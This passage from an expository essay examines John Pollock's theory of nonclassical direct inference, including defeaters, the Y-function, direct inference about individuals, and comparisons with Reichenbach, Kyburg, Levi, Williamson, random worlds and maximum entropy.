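The outer probability of "within δ of r" is 1 for every positive δ, but Pollock's rule licenses the conclusion that prob(A/C) is exactly r. His reason is that the conclusions for all the tolerances "jointly entail" the exact value. They do, because r is the only number within every positive distance of r. It is harder to say whether someone with a default reason for each of infinitely many conclusions also has a default reason for all of them together.

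Exact agreement would have probability 1 under countable additivity, a standard axiom of mathematical probability. The axiom extends the ordinary addition rule to infinite lists of events, so that if no two events on a list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Every C whose rate differs from r belongs to at least one of the following groups: those whose rates differ by more than .1, by more than .01, by more than .001, and so on. Each group has probability 0, so with countable additivity all the groups together would also have probability 0.

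Pollock declines to use the axiom. He writes in a footnote that most of the important writers on the foundations of probability have questioned or rejected it, and he names Bruno de Finetti, Reichenbach, Richard Jeffrey, Brian Skyrms, Leonard Savage and Henry Kyburg. He adds that his 2006 book, *Thinking about Acting*, contains a compelling counterexample. Without the axiom, he says, he has to settle for the more complex formulation with δ.

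Pollock could not adopt countable additivity for all proportions without giving up one of his other assumptions. By the argument about repeated drivers, each single member of an infinite set makes up a proportion 0 of it. Each of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore makes up a proportion 0 of the set of whole numbers. Countable additivity would then give the whole set a proportion 0 of itself, but that proportion is 1.

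Without it, the step from "within every δ" to "exactly r" can fail. For example, the nth class in an infinite list might have an accident rate of .07 + .01/n, so that the first class has a rate of .08, the tenth .071 and the hundredth .0701. Only the first 99 classes are more than .0001 away from .07, and 99 classes make up a proportion 0 of an infinite list. For any other tolerance, too, only finitely many classes fall outside. So for each δ, the probability that a class on the list has a rate within δ of .07 is 1, yet no class has a rate of exactly .07. Someone who reasoned as Pollock does would reach a false conclusion about every class on the list.

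The example shows that the exact conclusion needs more support than the probabilities for the separate tolerances can give. It does not prove that the conclusion is false for the subproperties of a real class, which do not form a list like this one.

Counting in finite sets does not provide that support either, because exact agreement becomes rarer as sets grow. If 300 of 1,000 things are A, about 5.5% of the 500-member subsets contain exactly 150 As. If 30,000 of 100,000 things are A, only about 0.55% of the 50,000-member subsets contain exactly 15,000, and the proportion approaches 0 as the sets grow further. Extending this result to infinite sets by Pollock's argument for approximate agreement would make the probability of exact agreement 0. The statistical syllogism would then give a reason to believe that the rate is *not* exactly r. In standard probability theory, which includes countable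 additivity, the closest comparable case gives the opposite result. The limiting share of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses is exactly 1/2 with probability 1. The repaired argument for the simple form of agreement gives neither result, because it covers only agreement within a tolerance.

The safest reading of the default rule is therefore that prob(A/C) is within any chosen tolerance of r. Finitely many such conclusions can be joined harmlessly, because the one with the smallest tolerance implies all the others. This is enough for an insurer, who might need the rate to the nearest thousandth but never needs it exactly. The tolerances add up if the rule is used repeatedly. If the rate for C is within .001 of the rate for B, and the rate for a narrower class is within .001 of the rate for C, then the rate for the narrower class is within .002 of the rate for B. One can allow for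 this by starting with a smaller tolerance.

### What changed after 1990

The 1984 article relied on only a restricted form of the principle of agreement, and Pollock calls the defense of nonclassical direct inference in his 1990 book "complex." In the newer derivation, agreement is one case of the general theorem about linear constraints, and the same step extends every case to infinite sets and properties.

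The assumptions changed too. According to a footnote in the 2007 manuscript, its projection principle is different from the one called "Projection" in the 1990 book, and more conservative. Pollock also mentions two principles that he had endorsed in 1990 and no longer needs for these results:

- The principle he calls Individuals is prob(Fxy/Gxy and y = a) = prob(Fxa/Gxa). For instance, the probability that a driver hits a car, given that the car is Tom's, equals the probability that a driver hits Tom's car.
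- The principle he calls PPROB is prob(F/G and prob(F/G) = r) = r. Adding the true value of a probability to the reference property leaves that probability as it was.

The statistical syllogism has the same role in both versions.

### The same rule as default independence

Pollock has a separate argument for people who are not persuaded by the derivation. He has found that many of them are willing to assume independence when they have no information to the contrary, but "balk" at nonclassical direct inference. Pollock replies that the two assumptions are equivalent whenever prob(C/B) is above 0. The proof takes two lines:

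prob(A and C/B) = prob(A/B and C) × prob(C/B), by the multiplication axiom.

So prob(A and C/B) = prob(A/B) × prob(C/B) exactly when prob(A/B and C) = prob(A/B).

In the second line, the left equation defines independence relative to B, and the right equation is the conclusion of nonclassical direct inference.

The 2007 manuscript omits the condition that prob(C/B) is above 0, but the equivalence fails without it. Let B be the real numbers, A the irrational numbers and C the rational numbers. Then prob(A and C/B) and prob(A/B) × prob(C/B) are both 0, so A and C count as independent, even though prob(A/B and C) is 0 and prob(A/B) is 1.

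Pollock gives an example, for a different purpose, that shows how close the two assumptions are in practice. Suppose that 33% of Xian cars come from a certain plant and 85% have power door locks. The probability of a defective lock is .3 for cars that have power locks and come from that plant, and .01 for all other cars. The overall rate of defective locks depends on the share of cars with both features. The axioms imply only that this share is between .18 and .33, so the overall rate is between about .06 and .11. Most people would assume that the two features are independent and multiply .33 by .85 to get a share of .28. The overall rate is then .3 × .28 + .01 × .72, or about .09.

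Anyone who accepts .28 is committed to about 85% of the cars from the plant having power locks, because .28 is about 85% of .33. The share among all Xians is also 85%, so this is nonclassical direct inference from all Xians to those from one plant. Pollock observes that probability theorists often reason in accordance with the rule, although they have never formally recognized it.

This argument shows that it is inconsistent to accept one assumption and reject the other under the same conditions. It gives no reason to accept either, so someone more confident that nonclassical direct inference is wrong could give up default independence instead. People may also have different conditions in mind. An engineer who assumes that power locks are independent of the plant may have thought about how the company assigns its models to plants and found no link, which is more than having no information.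 The equivalence then commits the engineer to nonclassical direct inference only after a similar search for a connection. Pollock's rule has a weaker condition, since it applies whenever we know of nothing that overrides it, so he has to rely on the derivation from the finite theorem to justify it.

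## How more specific information overrides the default

The default rule comes from counting the ways of choosing A, B and C that fit the known facts. In nearly all of them, A occurs at about the same rate in C as in B. A new fact about these properties rules out many of the choices. If the rest cluster around a different value, Pollock holds that we should expect that value instead.

Pollock's reason comes from the statistical syllogism. Given only that C is a subproperty of B and that prob(A/B) = r, the probability is 1 that prob(A/C) is close to r. Suppose we then learn that C is also a subproperty of D, that D is a subproperty of B, and that prob(A/D) is a different number, s. Given this further information, the probability is 1 that prob(A/C) is close to s, and therefore 0 that it is close to r. The syllogism has a defeater for cases where more specific information makes its conclusion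 less probable, so the new information undercuts the inference to r. It also gives us a reason to expect prob(A/C) to be close to s.

### A known rate for a class in between

Subproperty defeat for nonclassical direct inference is the rule that if C lies inside D, D lies inside B, and the rate of A in D is s, then the expectable value of prob(A/C) is s, whatever the rate in B. By the principle of agreement, nearly all large subsets of D have a rate close to s. Members of B outside D don't affect this, since no subset of D contains them.

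This is why the car owners' accident rate of .06 replaced .07 for narrower groups of owners in the earlier example. The default of .07 still applies to the whole group of drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha, because some of them may not own their cars. The two expectations are consistent because, by default, 90% of these drivers are owners and 10% are non-owners, whose rate is .16, and .9 × .06 + .1 × .16 = .07.

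Since default independence is equivalent to nonclassical direct inference, a known rate for an intermediate class can also override an assumption of independence. In Pollock's example, 15% of vertebrates are more than a year old and 80% are fish. If age and being a fish are independent, 12% of vertebrates (0.15 × 0.8) are fish more than a year old. Suppose we then learn that 20% of aquatic animals are more than a year old. All fish are aquatic, so we should use 20% as the rate for fish, and the estimate becomes 16% (0.2 × 0.8). "Aquatic animal" has to mean "aquatic vertebrate" here, because the rule requires a subclass of vertebrates.

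The example shows how the rule works, but its figures cannot all be true. Fish more than a year old cannot make up 16% of vertebrates if only 15% of vertebrates are that old. The premises already conflict, since aquatic vertebrates include all fish and so make up at least 80% of vertebrates. If 20% of aquatic vertebrates were more than a year old, those animals alone would be at least 16% of vertebrates. Pollock's theorems apply only to consistent sets of facts. If fish made up 60% of vertebrates instead, the figures would be consistent, and the estimate would rise from 0.09 to 0.12.

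### Properties that overlap

A deck of 52 cards has two red kings, so the probability that a card is a red king is 1/26. The default rule would give the same probability that a heart is a red king. But all red kings and all hearts are red, while only half the deck is. Knowing that a card is a heart therefore rules out that it is black, which is one way it could fail to be a red king.

Pollock calls this overlap defeat. Suppose that, among the Bs, everything that is A has some further property G, and so does everything that is C. If G is not certain for Bs in general, we should no longer expect prob(A/B and C) to equal prob(A/B). The expectable value is instead

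prob(A/B) ÷ prob(G/B).

For the hearts this is 1/26 ÷ 1/2 = 1/13, which is the true value, because one heart in thirteen is a king.

The formula follows from the rule for a class in between. Here that class is the red cards, which include the hearts and are part of the deck. We can calculate their rate from the axioms without collecting separate statistics. If 1/26 of the deck are red kings and half the deck is red, then 1/13 of the red cards are red kings. By the default rule, we then expect the same rate among the hearts.

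Pollock writes that, to the best of his knowledge, no one had noticed this rule in the literature on probability. He suggests that it might be more basic than the ordinary default, because the default is the special case in which every B has G.

A deck of cards is too small for the principle of agreement to be of much use. Only 52% of the sets of 13 red cards contain exactly one king. The rule gives exactly the right answer for hearts because each suit has one king.

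Further information can in turn override the overlap rule. Consider the three court cards of hearts (the jack, queen and king). If we know only that they are red, the rule gives a probability of 1/13 that a given one of them is a red king. But these cards and the red kings are all red court cards, of which the deck has six. Using this narrower property gives 2/52 ÷ 6/52 = 1/3, which is again the true value.

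Overlap also affects independence. In *Probabilities for AI*, Pollock imagines a town that allows only commercial buildings to be painted grey or have more than one storey. Suppose 10% of the town's buildings are grey, 20% are multi-storey and 40% are commercial. It is equally tempting to assume that the two features are independent among all buildings and that they are independent among commercial buildings, but these assumptions give different results. Independence among all buildings would make 2% of them both grey and multi-storey. Among commercial buildings, a quarter are grey and half are multi-storey, so independence would make an eighth of them both, or 5% of all the town's buildings.

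The two assumptions contradict each other, and Pollock says we may not know intuitively which to keep. Under his theory, we should assume independence among commercial buildings, because this accounts for both features requiring a commercial building. In general, if A and C have rates r and s among the Bs and both require G, which has a rate of g, we should expect a share rs/g of the Bs to be both A and C. We divide by g because multiplying r by s counts the requirement G twice.

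### Why a defeater cannot be built automatically

Overlap defeat seems to threaten every use of the default rule, because for any A and C, there is some property that both require. For example, everything that is A is "A or C," and so is everything that is C.

If this property counted as a defeater, the results would be absurd. Suppose that 7,000 of the 100,000 Maryland drivers have an accident, 500 have a girlfriend named Martha, and 35 are in both groups. Then 7,465 drivers have an accident or have a girlfriend named Martha, and 94% of them have an accident. Under the overlap rule, we would expect an accident rate of 94% among the drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha. A similar property exists for any other name.

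Pollock replies that a defeater has to add information. The premises of the default inference already guarantee that "A or C" exists, that A and C each entail it, and that it has some rate. Adding these facts to the description excludes none of the ways of choosing A, B and C, so the expectable value of prob(A/B and C) is still r. The 94% figure came from assuming the overlap of 35 drivers that the default rule predicts, which no one had observed.

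Knowing only that some suitable property exists, without knowing which one, also adds nothing. Pollock uses a small example to show that a probability given a specific thing can differ from a probability given that there is such a thing. Take the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The pairs in which the first number is smaller than the second are (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), and the first number is 1 in a third of them. But the numbers that are smaller than *some* number of the three are 0 and 1, and half of these are 1. So a result about triples of properties together with a specific G does not carry over to triples for which some G exists.

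Pollock extends the point to any property that a formula generates from A, B and C, such as "A or C or E" for a fixed E. We must pick out the property in what he calls a "substantive way". Being a commercial building meets this condition, because we learn from the building code that a building must be commercial to have either feature.

Measuring the rate of "A or C" would provide new information, but it would leave nothing to estimate. If a survey found that 7,440 drivers either have an accident or have a girlfriend named Martha, then 7,000 + 500 − 7,440 = 60 drivers must be in both groups. The accident rate among drivers with a girlfriend named Martha would therefore be 60/500, or 12%.

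### Two relevant classes

The rules so far do not help when C lies inside two classes with different known rates and neither class lies inside the other. Suppose a disease affects 10% of a group of patients and, for each of two tests, 40% of the patients who test positive have it. The default rule gives a probability of .4 for patients who test positive on both, but most people would expect it to be higher. If the two rates were instead .7 and .75, the default would support two incompatible answers. In his 1990 book, Pollock concluded that such inferences defeat each other, which leaves no answer.

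His later theory supplies one. Let U be the wider class, here all the patients, and let A be the disease. The base rate prob(A/U) is a. Let B and C be positive results on the two tests, and let r be the rate of the disease among the Bs and s the rate among the Cs. For patients who are both B and C, we should expect the rate

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

With r = s = .4 and a = .1, this is .144/.18 = .8.

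The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. The base rate of .1 gives odds of 1/9, and the probability of .4 after one positive test gives odds of 2/3, so the test multiplies the odds by 6. If a second positive test also multiplies them by 6, the odds become 4, which is a probability of .8.

The second test has the same effect as the first only if two conditions hold, which Pollock together calls Y-independence:

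- Among patients with the disease, those who test positive on the first test are as likely as the others to test positive on the second.
- The same is true among patients without the disease.

The following figures for 10,000 patients satisfy both conditions. Each test detects 60% of the patients with the disease and gives a false positive for 10% of the rest.

| Patients | With the disease | Without it | Share with the disease |
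|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.1 |
| Positive on the first test | 600 | 900 | 0.4 |
| Positive on the second test | 600 | 900 | 0.4 |
| Positive on both | 360 | 90 | 0.8 |

Both conditions are default expectations. Each results from applying nonclassical direct inference to the second test, once among the patients with the disease and once among those without it. But the default rule also seems to support independence among all the patients. Each test is positive for 15% of them, so independence would mean that 2.25%, or 225 patients, test positive on both, but the table has 450. Pollock proves that when A is relevant to both B and C, these three independence assumptions cannot all be true. He keeps the two within the groups because the count that supports them uses the known rates of disease.

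The Y-function includes the original default as a special case. If s equals the base rate a, so that being C makes no difference to A in the wider class, Y(r, s : a) is r. When r and s are both above the base rate, the result is higher than either, and when both are below it, the result is lower than either. For r = .7, s = .75 and a = .6, Y(r, s : a) is about .82.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, a. Pollock credits the computer scientist Joseph Halpern with pointing out that setting a = .5 gives Dempster's rule, a well-known method for combining evidence. For two positive tests at .4 each, this rule gives about .31, so the second positive result would make the disease less likely. Even when the base rate is unknown, Pollock does not recommend .5, because the values of r and s change the expectable base rate. One then has to solve a set of equations numerically to find it.

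The function also combines any number of rates, in any order. In Pollock's *Joint Probabilities*, ten sensors are used to detect an event with a base rate of .15. Six give positive readings, each of which alone would make the event's probability between .68 and .90, and four give negative readings, each of which alone would make it between .03 and .12. Pollock reports a combined probability of .25, but the formula gives that value for a base rate of .5. For the example's base rate of .15, it gives more than .999. The result is this high because a reading that raises the probability from .15 to .9 is strong evidence for the event, while one that lowers it from .15 to .12 is weak evidence against it.

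### A defeater that follows from the others

Using the Y-function, Pollock derived a kind of defeat that he had treated as basic in 1990. Suppose that 98% of people with a certain enzyme in their blood have a disease Pollock calls Roderick's syndrome. The rate is also 98% among redheads with the enzyme, but only 32% among people with the enzyme who are undergoing radiation therapy. Jerome has the enzyme, has red hair, and is undergoing radiation therapy.

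The radiation figure defeats the inference from "Jerome has the enzyme" to "Jerome has the disease." It does not directly defeat the inference from "Jerome is a redhead with the enzyme," because people in radiation therapy are not a subclass of redheads. But his red hair should not make it reasonable to conclude that he has the disease.

If we take people with the enzyme as the wider class, we can combine the two rates as Y(.98, .32 : .98) = .32. So we should expect a rate of 32% among redheads with the enzyme who are undergoing radiation therapy. These people are a subclass of redheads with the enzyme, and their lower rate defeats the second inference as well.

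### When the Y-function itself gives way

Pollock tested the formula in a small experiment. Thirteen people each looked for the words "box" and "cat" in 100 paragraphs of 100 words, with five seconds per paragraph. "Box" was in 40 of the paragraphs and "cat" in 35. For each of the 78 pairs of people, he compared the formula's prediction with how often a word was absent when neither person had seen it. The average ratio of the observed to the predicted figure was 0.995, with a mean deviation of 0.013.

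The result agrees with the formula, but the test may not be very demanding. Suppose each person overlooks "box" in a fifth of the paragraphs that contain it and never reports it where it is absent. The formula predicts that the word is absent in 97.4% of the cases in which neither person sees it. Dempster's rule, which Pollock says is systematically wrong here, predicts 98.3%. The difference between the two predictions is smaller than the mean deviation in Pollock's data.

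The Y-estimate is a default like the others, so evidence against either independence condition overrides it. To show how much such evidence matters, Pollock defines two ratios. The first, α, is the rate of C among things that are both A and B divided by its rate among all As. The second, β, is the same ratio for things that are not A. The true odds of A given both B and C are the odds from the Y-function multiplied by α/β.

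In the example of the two tests, suppose some harmless condition tends to trigger both. Of the 900 healthy patients who test positive on the first, 450 instead of 90 now also test positive on the second. So β is 5, and if α is still 1, the odds fall from 4 to 4/5. The probability of disease after two positive tests is then 360/810, or about .44, which is hardly more than after one.

Causes often violate the first condition. Poisoning someone and shooting him both tend to cause death. His death is some evidence that he was poisoned, but weaker evidence if we know he was also shot. So α is below 1, and Pollock says we can then expect only that the probability of death is lower than the Y-function's value. He thinks the conditions are usually reasonable for tests and sensors, where A causes the readings. But if some events are easier to detect than others, one sensor's success suggests that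 the event is easy to detect, which makes the other sensor's success more likely. This puts α above 1, and the Y-function's value is then too low.

If we know the rates for easy and hard events separately, we can solve this problem by applying the Y-function to each kind and adding the two results. Dividing the cases also works when the sensors' reliability depends on the circumstances. We estimate the probability in each set of circumstances and average the estimates, weighting each by how likely those circumstances are given both readings.

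## Individuals, and rival accounts of why they inherit a general rate

The default rule gives an expected accident rate for a class of drivers, but an insurer has to set a premium for Tom. To get from classes to individuals, Pollock first defines definite probability. Let K be the conjunction of everything the insurer knows. The definite probability of P, written PROB(P), is the proportion of P-worlds among the physically possible worlds in which K is true. In the later version of the manuscript, Pollock replaces what the insurer knows with what he is warranted in believing, which is what he would be justified in believing if he could do all the relevant reasoning.

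A definite probability therefore depends on what someone knows as well as on the statistics. When the mechanic finds that the lock on one Xian is broken, that fact becomes part of K. The lock is then defective in every world where K is true, so the definite probability becomes 1. Rudolf Carnap's logical probability has the same form, but he thought that logic alone fixes the proportions. For Pollock, they depend on which nomic probabilities happen to hold, and we discover those by statistical induction.

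### One driver with infinitely many possible instances

Pollock then proves what he calls a representation theorem:

PROB(Fa) = prob(Fx/x = a and K).

The right-hand side contains a variable, so it has the form of an indefinite probability, but only one object can satisfy its reference property. The instances of "x is Tom and K" are the pairs ⟨w, Tom⟩ for which K is true in the world w, so there is exactly one pair for each such world. By the crossproduct principle, the share of these pairs in which Tom has an accident equals the share of these worlds in which he has one.

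K includes the fact that Tom is a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, so "x is Tom and K" is a subproperty of "twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland." The accident rate for the wider property is .07. By nonclassical direct inference, we should expect the same rate for the narrower one, and by the theorem that rate is the definite probability that Tom will have an accident.

Tom is only one person, but he can be paired with infinitely many possible worlds. The insurer doesn't know tomorrow's weather in Baltimore or the number of leaves on any tree there, and worlds that differ in these ways supply different instances of "x is Tom and K." If only actual members counted, the class would contain just Tom, and its accident rate would be 0 or 1, not 7%. Paul Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* describes the trouble this causes for theories that use actual frequencies. If narrower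 classes always took priority, this class would override all the others, and no useful direct inference would be possible.

As well as infinitely many instances, Pollock's theorem requires the narrower property to make up a proportion above 0 of the wider class. But Tom's instances, across all the worlds that fit what the insurer knows, probably make up a proportion 0 of all physically possible drivers. The counting argument for finite sets doesn't need this condition, since nearly all large enough subsets agree with the whole, however small a fraction of it they are. But Pollock extends the argument to infinite sets by taking finite samples from them, and nearly every such sample would contain no instance of Tom. The step to individuals therefore needs a somewhat stronger theorem than the one he proves.

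The defeaters carry over from classes to individuals. If Tom owns his car, and owners have an accident rate of .06, this rate replaces .07. Pollock found both the basic inference and this preference for the narrower class in Reichenbach. According to Pollock, Henry Kyburg was the first to observe that these two principles are not a complete theory. Overlap defeat also applies to individuals, so if we know that a face-down card is a heart, the probability that it is a red king is 1/13, not 1/26.

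Leeds, Pollock and Kyburg (1985) discussed this part of Pollock's 1983 theory in *A problem about frequencies in direct inference*, and Pollock (1985) replied in *Reply to Leeds*. Leeds (1994) returned to the subject in *A note on Pollock's system of direct inference*, after Pollock had replaced the 1983 theory in his 1990 book.

### A Bayesian objection to the syllogism

Bayesians, who start from degrees of belief, object to the statistical syllogism, on which all of this depends. They distinguish between a fact that leaves a conclusion highly probable and one that makes it more probable. Suppose that 97% of all Maryland drivers avoid accidents in a given year, but only 93% of the twenty-year-old men among them do. Learning that a driver is a twenty-year-old man lowers the probability that he will avoid an accident from .97 to .93. Yet under the syllogism, that same fact is a strong reason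 to believe that he will avoid one. Many Bayesians would say that a fact cannot be a reason to believe something if it makes that thing less probable.

Classical direct inference escapes this objection because it concludes only that the probability is .93, which a Bayesian can accept. The objection also has little force against Pollock's use of the syllogism for classes. If we know nothing about A and C, the expectable value of prob(A/C) is .5, so the probability that it is close to .07 is 0. Learning that C lies inside B and that prob(A/B) = .07 raises that probability to 1, the largest possible increase. A Bayesian may still doubt that proportions among possible worlds exist or can be known, and this doubt applies equally to Pollock's definitions of PROB and prob.

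### Reichenbach, Kyburg and Levi

For these three philosophers, direct inference is about individuals from the start. Reichenbach held that a probability is, strictly speaking, the limit of a frequency in an infinite sequence of cases. A single case has a probability only in a looser sense, in that we transfer the number to Tom because we have to act. This view's strength is that it stays close to what statisticians can measure. It uses the narrowest class with reliable statistics and makes no claim about classes that nobody has studied.

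It gives no answer when we have statistics for two overlapping classes but not for their overlap. In an example from Thorn, 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live for at least twelve years. Flint, a dachshund, is both, and we have no figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such cases until we have the missing figures.

Kyburg, who published a full theory in 1974, also began with known frequencies, but he allowed them to be intervals. As Thorn describes the theory, a narrower class overrides a broader one only if its range does not contain the broader class's range. For example, if 25% of Californians have a university degree, and all we know about southern Californians is that their rate is between 10% and 40%, we can still use the 25% figure for a particular southern Californian, because it lies within that range. All we know about the rate for the class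 containing only Tom is that it lies between 0 and 1. That range contains every other, so the class never overrides a broader one. For Flint, Thorn considers it reasonable to conclude that the probability is between .4 and .6, citing a later book by Kyburg and Choh Man Teng for this approach.

Kyburg's rule allows the insurer to ignore the name of Tom's girlfriend without assuming anything about the 500 drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha. As far as the insurer knows, their rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so Tom's probability remains .07. The strongest point in Kyburg's favor is that this probability rests on a frequency for which there is evidence. The argument doesn't require possible worlds or a claim that an unstudied class resembles a studied one. Pollock reaches the same number for Tom, but only by estimating the rate for everyone like him.

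Kyburg's and Pollock's answers can also conflict. If 70% of all dogs live for at least twelve years, then small-breed dogs and boarhounds both have below-average rates. For dogs that are both, Pollock's Y-function combines the two rates into .3, which is outside Kyburg's interval from .4 to .6. That interval is bounded by the two known rates, regardless of how they compare with the base rate.

Thorn argues that the conditions for defeat in Kyburg's theory and in Pollock's 1990 theory allow some inferences that ought to fail. In a variation on the driver example, we learn that the rate for drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha is between .07 and .5. Because .07 is inside this range, Kyburg's rule keeps it as the rate for Tom, even though every other value in the range is higher.

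Kyburg and Pollock also had to deal with artificial classes. One example is the class made up of Tom and all the Maryland drivers of his age and sex who have an accident this year. If there are about 7,000 of these drivers, the accident rate in the class is over 99.9%. This class is also narrower than the class of all Maryland drivers of Tom's age and sex. Kyburg, who discovered the problem in 1961, and Pollock, in his earlier theory, excluded such classes by requiring projectible properties. In the later theory, Pollock can reply that a defeater has to add information, and that we could construct a class like this for any driver, so constructing one for Tom tells us nothing new about him.

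Isaac Levi objected to Kyburg's theory in his 1977 article *Direct Inference*. Levi begins with chances, which belong to kinds of trial, such as drawing a name at random from a list of all 100,000 drivers. The chance that a random draw yields a driver who has an accident is .07. If we know only that Tom's name was drawn this way, we should be .07 confident that he will have an accident. If we also know that his girlfriend is named Martha, then to remain .07 confident we need to know that this makes no difference to the chance, not merely be unaware of any difference.

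Levi's condition has a practical basis, because insurers seldom draw customers at random. Tom may have come in because another company refused to cover him, and people who arrive that way probably have more accidents than the average for their age. Levi's view makes explicit what an insurer would need to know to rule this out, but it leaves many ordinary questions open. If we do not know how Tom was selected, the rate of .07 does not settle how confident we should be, and Levi allowed a person's probabilities to be indeterminate in such cases. Pollock would treat a known selection effect as a defeater, but he does not require evidence that there is none.

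### Can a Bayesian follow the narrowest-class rule?

Levi also pointed out that Kyburg's theory conflicts with Bayesian conditionalization, the rule that a person who learns E should adopt the probabilities that he previously assigned given E. More recently, Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, derived a contradiction from the narrowest-class rule itself. Cheesewright is 21. We know that 17% of 21-year-olds get a cough within a year, and that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. The rule seems to give these probabilities that Cheesewright will get a cough:

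- .17 if we know only that he is 21
- .97 if we also know that he has tuberculosis
- .17 if we instead know that he does not have tuberculosis, because there are no statistics for 21-year-olds without it

Let s be the probability that he has tuberculosis, given that he is 21 and given both statistics. If all three figures are conditional probabilities from a single function, the first must be an average of the other two:

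.17 = .97s + .17(1 − s).

This holds only if s = 0, but the rule was supposed to apply when tuberculosis is possible. Williamson concludes that standard Bayesians cannot use the rule to explain induction. He finds that David Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties degrees of belief to the chances of single events, also fits badly with standard Bayesianism. He defends a nonstandard objective Bayesianism that he argues can accommodate direct inference.

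The contradiction depends on the third figure, which Pollock's theory does not support. If people with tuberculosis cough more than average, the rest must cough less. In nearly all the arrangements that fit the two known rates, about 9.5% of 21-year-olds have tuberculosis and about 8.6% of the others get a cough. These estimates are consistent with the overall rate of 17%. They would be poor estimates of the actual figures, since far fewer than 9.5% of people have tuberculosis in most countries, but anyone with data on its prevalence would use that instead.

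Pollock can keep conditionalization for facts about Cheesewright, because PROB(P/Q) is the proportion of P-worlds among the worlds in which both Q and K are true. Learning a statistic, by contrast, rules out no worlds, because a nomic probability is a proportion over all physically possible worlds and so has the same value in each of them. Learning the statistic instead changes the estimates of other unknown proportions, and these estimates do not have to come from a single earlier probability function.

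### Random worlds

In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller proposed the random-worlds method, which produces degrees of belief about individuals by counting worlds. A world here is a complete description of a finite collection of things, specifying which properties each thing has and which thing each name refers to. One takes the worlds that fit everything known and finds the fraction in which the statement of interest is true. The degree of belief is the limit of this fraction as the collection grows and approximate statistics such as "about 7%" become more exact.

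Suppose the method is applied to ten drivers, including Tom, three of whom have an accident. There are 120 ways to choose the three, and Tom is among them in 36, so the degree of belief that he has an accident is .3. Adding that Tom's girlfriend is named Martha leaves this at .3, because the number of ways to assign girlfriends' names to the other nine drivers is the same for each choice of the three who have accidents.

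Now suppose that Tom is one of five drivers who own their cars, and that exactly one of the five has an accident. This leaves 5 × 10 = 50 ways to choose the three drivers. Tom is one of the three in 10 of these, so the degree of belief falls to .2, the rate among owners.

Reichenbach needs one rule to prefer the narrower class and another to pass over classes without statistics. In the random-worlds method, both rules follow from giving every world equal weight. The method also needs no list of permitted classes. According to Thorn, Bacchus's 1990 theory lacked such a list, and Bacchus called for a "theory of relevance" to fill the gap. Proponents of random worlds can therefore claim to explain direct inference, where others only state rules for it. Their explanation depends on whether equal weighting is justified, and equal weighting is open to objections that also affect Pollock.

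As Carnap had already noticed and Williamson explains, if every complete description has the same probability, observing some individuals teaches us nothing about others. After watching a thousand drivers and seeing 70 accidents, we would still assign a probability of .5 to the next driver having an accident. The random-worlds method can use a general rate once we have it, but it cannot infer that rate from a sample. Pollock doesn't get rates from counting either, since he has a separate theory of statistical induction for that.

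The methods differ more when two classes have different rates. Pollock notes in a footnote that the random-worlds method yields his Y-function only under very restrictive assumptions and only when the base rate is .5, in which case the Y-function coincides with Dempster's rule.

### Why the peak is also a maximum of entropy

In his proof, Pollock finds the cell sizes x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> that maximize u!/(x<sub>1</sub>! × … × x<sub>n</sub>!), the number of ways to divide u things. For large sets, these sizes also maximize entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread over a set of possibilities. If p<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub>/u is the proportion in cell i, the entropy is

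H = −(p<sub>1</sub> ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub> ln p<sub>n</sub>).

To see the connection, replace ln m! by m ln m − m, which is Stirling's formula without its smaller terms. The logarithm of the number of ways becomes

u ln u − u − (x<sub>1</sub> ln x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>) − … − (x<sub>n</sub> ln x<sub>n</sub> − x<sub>n</sub>).

The sizes add up to u, so the terms without logarithms cancel, leaving u × H. The number of ways is therefore roughly e<sup>uH</sup>. When u is large, a small difference in entropy makes an enormous difference in the number of ways.

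We can check this with the earlier example in which 30% of B is A and C is half of B. The entropy of the four cells is about 1.3040 when 30% of C is also A, and about 1.2980 when 35% of C is A. The difference is about .006. With 1,000 members, e raised to 1,000 times the unrounded difference is about 390, the same ratio that Pollock's method gave.

Entropy also explains why the peak is where A and C are independent. The entropy of the four cells is the entropy of the division into A and not-A, plus the entropy of the division into C and not-C, minus the mutual information of the two divisions. Mutual information is never negative, and it is 0 only if A and C are independent. Once the sizes of A and C are fixed, the first two terms are fixed, so the entropy is highest when A and C are independent. The rate of A in C is then the same as in B.

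The physicist E. T. Jaynes had argued since 1957 that, when we know only some facts about a probability distribution, we should adopt the one with the highest entropy among those that fit the facts. His reason was that any other choice would assume information we don't have. For example, if we expect an accident rate of 10% for drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha, we are claiming a connection between the name and accidents. On this view, assuming independence makes no such claim, so we don't need to count subsets to justify it.

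Grove, Halpern and Koller showed in 1994 that random worlds agrees with maximum entropy when the knowledge is about properties of single things, such as being a driver or owning a car, though this does not extend in general to relations between things. Jaynes's principle, random worlds and Pollock's theorem therefore often give the same numbers, but for different reasons. Jaynes treats the number as the least committed degree of belief, while Pollock treats it as a default estimate of an objective rate. Pollock can apply the statistical syllogism only if nearly all the arrangements are close to the peak.

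### Thorn's argument from accuracy

Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, observes that people who prefer narrower classes seldom give a reason. Carnap's principle that a person should use all the available evidence does not by itself justify the preference. Suppose we know that 60% of the Rs are T, that 90% of a narrower class are T, and that c belongs to both classes. The principle requires our probability that c is T to equal our prior probability given all these facts, but that prior probability need not be .9.

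Thorn's own argument is about accuracy. He considers a population divided into the finest categories we can distinguish. He compares policies for assigning each member a probability of belonging to a target class, and he requires them to be principled, meaning that they assign the same probability to any two members of the same category. This excludes an oracle that knows which drivers will have accidents and lucky guesses about particular people.

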